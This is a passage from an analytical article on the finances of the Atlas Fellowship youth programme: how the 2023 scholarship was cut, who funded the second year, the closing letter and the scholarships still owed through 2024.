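At face value, 99 awards of $10,000 and 134 of $1,000 come to $1,124,000, but Atlas recorded at most $994,000 for them. The gap is probably due in part to the discount Atlas applied to scholarships due in later years, and some winners may have declined the money. Atlas also made a few small grants to outside projects, including about $11,000 each to GiveWell and to FAR AI, an AI safety research group. It also paid for an air-quality project in India.

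The cost per student fell by about a third, but non-grant spending per student doubled to about $39,000. Premises were the largest item, at $1,128,264. The three programmes ran for at most 33 days in total, so Atlas was presumably paying for space all year. Subtracting the $363,915 it earned from renting out property lowers non-grant spending to about $34,900 per student.

Some of the increase may not be real. Effective Ventures may have paid $2 million of the first year's bills. If it did, and all of that went on running costs, the 2022 figure without grants would be about $37,800 per student, almost the same as in 2023. Atlas's spending on pay also more than quadrupled while its reported staff grew only from 11 to 15, which suggests that its 2022 figures left out some costs.

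### Who paid for the second year

Atlas's total income for 2023 was $4,906,643, of which $4,454,744 came from donors. Open Philanthropy's April grant made up $2 million of the donations, and the remaining amount, about $2.45 million, came from other sources.

The most likely source is Factor Philanthropy, a charity in Palo Alto created on 13 July 2023, two days before the first of Atlas's advertised summer sessions. Its only grant that year was $3,440,000 to Atlas, according to Siviq's *Factor Philanthropy Inc*. Factor's president was Claire Zabel, who had investigated Open Philanthropy's first grant to Atlas. Factor's only grant in 2024 was also to Atlas, for $672,190, according to Grantable's *Factor Philanthropy Inc*.

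Atlas's own accounts match this to within a dollar. Donors owed Atlas $1,840,000 at the start of 2023. Atlas recorded another $4,454,744 in contributions during the year, and donors still owed it $854,743 at the end, so they must have paid $5,440,001 in 2023. Subtracting Factor's $3,440,000 leaves Open Philanthropy's $2 million, plus a dollar from rounding.

On this reading, the unexplained $2.45 million is about $1.6 million that Factor paid in 2023 plus the $854,743 still to come, much of which was probably Factor's 2024 grant. The other $1.84 million that Factor paid in 2023 would be money Atlas had already counted as income for 2022.

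If Open Philanthropy's money made up only $2 million of the cash that arrived in 2023, its December grant of $1.8 million had already reached Atlas by New Year. The $1.84 million in the 2022 accounts would then not be that grant, promised but not yet paid, and the similar size of the two sums would be a coincidence. The dates allow for this, because both Open Philanthropy grants could fall within the financial year of National Philanthropic Trust, which paid Atlas $3.8 million. That year ran from July 2022 to June 2023, according to the trust's *The 2023 Annual Report* (2023).

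Factor's return omits its donor's name, but a single donor, or a family that the rules treat as one, seems to have supplied the whole $4.44 million that Factor raised in 2023. When a US charity works out how much of its support comes from the public, it generally counts each private donor's gifts only up to 2% of its total support. Factor counted $88,954, which is 2% of its total support of $4,447,712. With two large donors, it would have counted twice as much.

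The unidentified donor put more into Atlas's second year than Open Philanthropy announced for it. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are an obvious guess, given Zabel's job, but Open Philanthropy's list of grants has no matching entry. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page describes it as advising a wide range of donors, so the money could equally have come from one of the others, or from someone with no connection to Open Philanthropy.

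### Why the scholarship shrank

Atlas advertised the $10,000 scholarship without explaining why it was so much smaller, and its closing letter does not mention the cut. Four explanations are plausible. The events behind three of them are on record, but no document connects any of them to the decision.

The loss of the FTX Future Fund is the best explanation for the smaller scholarship, because the sums are so large. Giving $50,000 to each of the 99 fellows would have cost another $3.96 million and taken spending in 2023 to about $8.4 million, against income of $4.9 million. Atlas also started the year owing far more in scholarships from 2022 than it had in cash, and its website for the 2023 round named only Open Philanthropy as its funder. But Atlas might have asked for less money because it wanted to give smaller scholarships, in which case the low income was not the reason for them.

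Atlas may also have decided that $10,000 would attract much the same students. A critic in the forum argument of February 2023 had made a similar guess about $25,000. The second round offers some support, since Atlas found 99 fellows while offering a fifth as much money. It had also planned two sessions, with more to be added if it received many strong applications, and it ran three. But this is weak evidence, because a selective programme can nearly always fill its places. The more important question is whether the best applicants of 2022 would have applied for $10,000, and Atlas published nothing that would settle it.

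Public criticism is the weakest of the explanations that rest on timing alone. The forum post appeared on 4 February and Atlas was advertising the smaller award by April, so the criticism did come first, but money was already tight. Open Philanthropy's December grant would have paid for only 36 scholarships of $50,000, with nothing left for food or teachers. Adding the $1.84 million that Atlas was owed at the end of the year brings the number to 72. Unless Atlas expected much more money, it would have had to make the awards smaller or far fewer even without the criticism. The criticism may have made the cut easier to decide on.

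The leadership also changed in April 2023, when Leopold Aschenbrenner replaced Jonas Vollmer as president and Ashley Lin and Sydney Von Arx became treasurer and secretary. This looks more like a board reshuffle than a new management with a new policy. Aschenbrenner was unpaid and is listed as working half an hour a week, while Vollmer received $93,710 that year, more than any other officer, and signed the closing letter in November. Atlas was also taking nominations and applications for the $10,000 award in April, so a new president had very little time to redesign it.

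### The closing letter

In November 2023 Vollmer told fellows, parents and supporters in a letter titled "November 2023 Update" that Atlas would run no more programmes. A mirror of Atlas's website has the full letter, and the EA Forum's reference page on the fellowship cites it.

Vollmer gave three reasons. He had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, but funding for such programmes had changed and was unlikely to support that scale. The programme had helped talented young people pursue ambitious projects, but to "a lesser degree than I initially hoped". And because AI was advancing rapidly, he and other staff thought they could do more good by working to make advanced AI safe.

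The letter does not mention FTX. "The funding landscape has changed" may well refer to FTX's collapse, since the Future Fund had backed Atlas partly because the programme could grow. But the phrase could also refer to other changes, such as more caution at Open Philanthropy, and Vollmer did not say which he meant.

His complaint was about growth, and he also did not say that Atlas had run out of money. At the 2023 cost per student, a programme for 300 people would need about $15 million a year, or somewhat less if they shared premises and staff. Donors had just contributed $4.45 million and might well have paid for another summer of about 90 students. Atlas could not have paid for one from its own reserves, which were $801,349 after subtracting the scholarships it owed.

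The second reason is unusually candid for a closing letter, and it fits poorly with what Atlas had published seven months earlier. In April it reported that the 2022 fellows had rated the programme 9 out of 10, both straight afterwards and several months later, in anonymous surveys that more than 80% of them answered. The median fellow also reported using reasoning techniques about once a week, up from about once a month. Atlas's impression was that the summer had been "fairly transformative" for about 30% of the fellows.

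These results are consistent with the letter. Vollmer said he had hoped students would start projects on large-scale problems, and a student can love a summer camp and think more carefully afterwards without doing that. Atlas also did not report how similar students who had not attended were doing. Vollmer wrote that the decision followed a thorough evaluation of the programme's impact, but the letter does not include the results, so outsiders cannot tell how far short Atlas fell.

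There were earlier signs of the third reason. On its website for the 2023 round, Atlas promised a special focus on artificial intelligence, and FAR AI was among the few organisations it funded that year. A programme for 17-year-olds takes many years to produce a researcher, so anyone who came to think powerful AI might arrive sooner had a good reason to do the work themselves.

Vollmer did not rank the reasons, but they depend on one another. A summer for 90 students might have been worth running for its own sake if the programme had been doing as well as he first hoped, and modest results per student could still have added up to a lot if funders had been ready to pay for 500. Since neither was the case, the staff were weighing a small programme of middling success against jobs in AI safety, which makes the decision to close fairly easy to understand. The collapse of FTX probably contributed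 by making growth less likely, but it does not seem to have forced the closure, which came a year later, after other donors had paid for a second summer.

### The money after the last programme

Atlas still spent $827,375 in 2024, after it had closed, including $604,359 on offices, premises and IT, most likely because a lease outlasted the programmes. Salaries and benefits came to only $43,651. Grantable lists the three remaining officers, Aschenbrenner, Lin and Von Arx, as each working half an hour a week without pay.

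Atlas's income that year was $640,674. Donors gave $299,939, less than half of the total, and investments brought in $123,086. The remaining $217,649 came from other sources, probably mostly rent, which had been Atlas's main income apart from donations in 2023.

These figures leave out the scholarship money paid to students, which appears instead as a reduction in what Atlas owed them. Scholarships payable fell by about $1.5 million over 2024, to $1,642,875, according to Siviq.

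Atlas must have paid out about $2.4 million in grants in 2023, more than twice the $1.02 million it recorded in new awards. It began the year owing $4.56 million in grants and ended it owing $3.15 million.

| | Grants awarded | Paid out (approximate) | Still owed at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6,106,500 | $1.5 million | $4,562,768 |
| 2023 | $1,021,425 | $2.4 million | $3,149,119 |
| 2024 | $10,000 | $1.5 million | $1,642,875 |

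By the end of 2024, Atlas had therefore paid about $5.5 million (77%) of the $7.1 million it had awarded. The amount paid is an estimate, because cancelling an award would also reduce Atlas's debt without any money reaching a student.

The remaining fellows seemed likely to receive their scholarships. At the end of 2023 Atlas had $2.92 million in cash, slightly less than it owed them, so it needed its donors to give what they had promised. A year later it had $2,173,971, enough to pay every outstanding scholarship with about $530,000 left over. The main risk was the cost of keeping the organisation open. Winners from 2022 could leave their money with Atlas until they finished their degrees, which for the youngest might be 2027 or later. Without new income, another two years of spending at the 2024 rate would use up the surplus and some of the scholarship money. That seems unlikely, because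 most of the 2024 spending was on premises that Atlas has little reason to keep now that the programme is closed.

No later accounts have appeared to confirm it. The most recent return on Lucidodata is for 2024. Atlas filed its 2022 return in mid-November 2023, so on the same timetable its 2025 return would not be due until November 2026.
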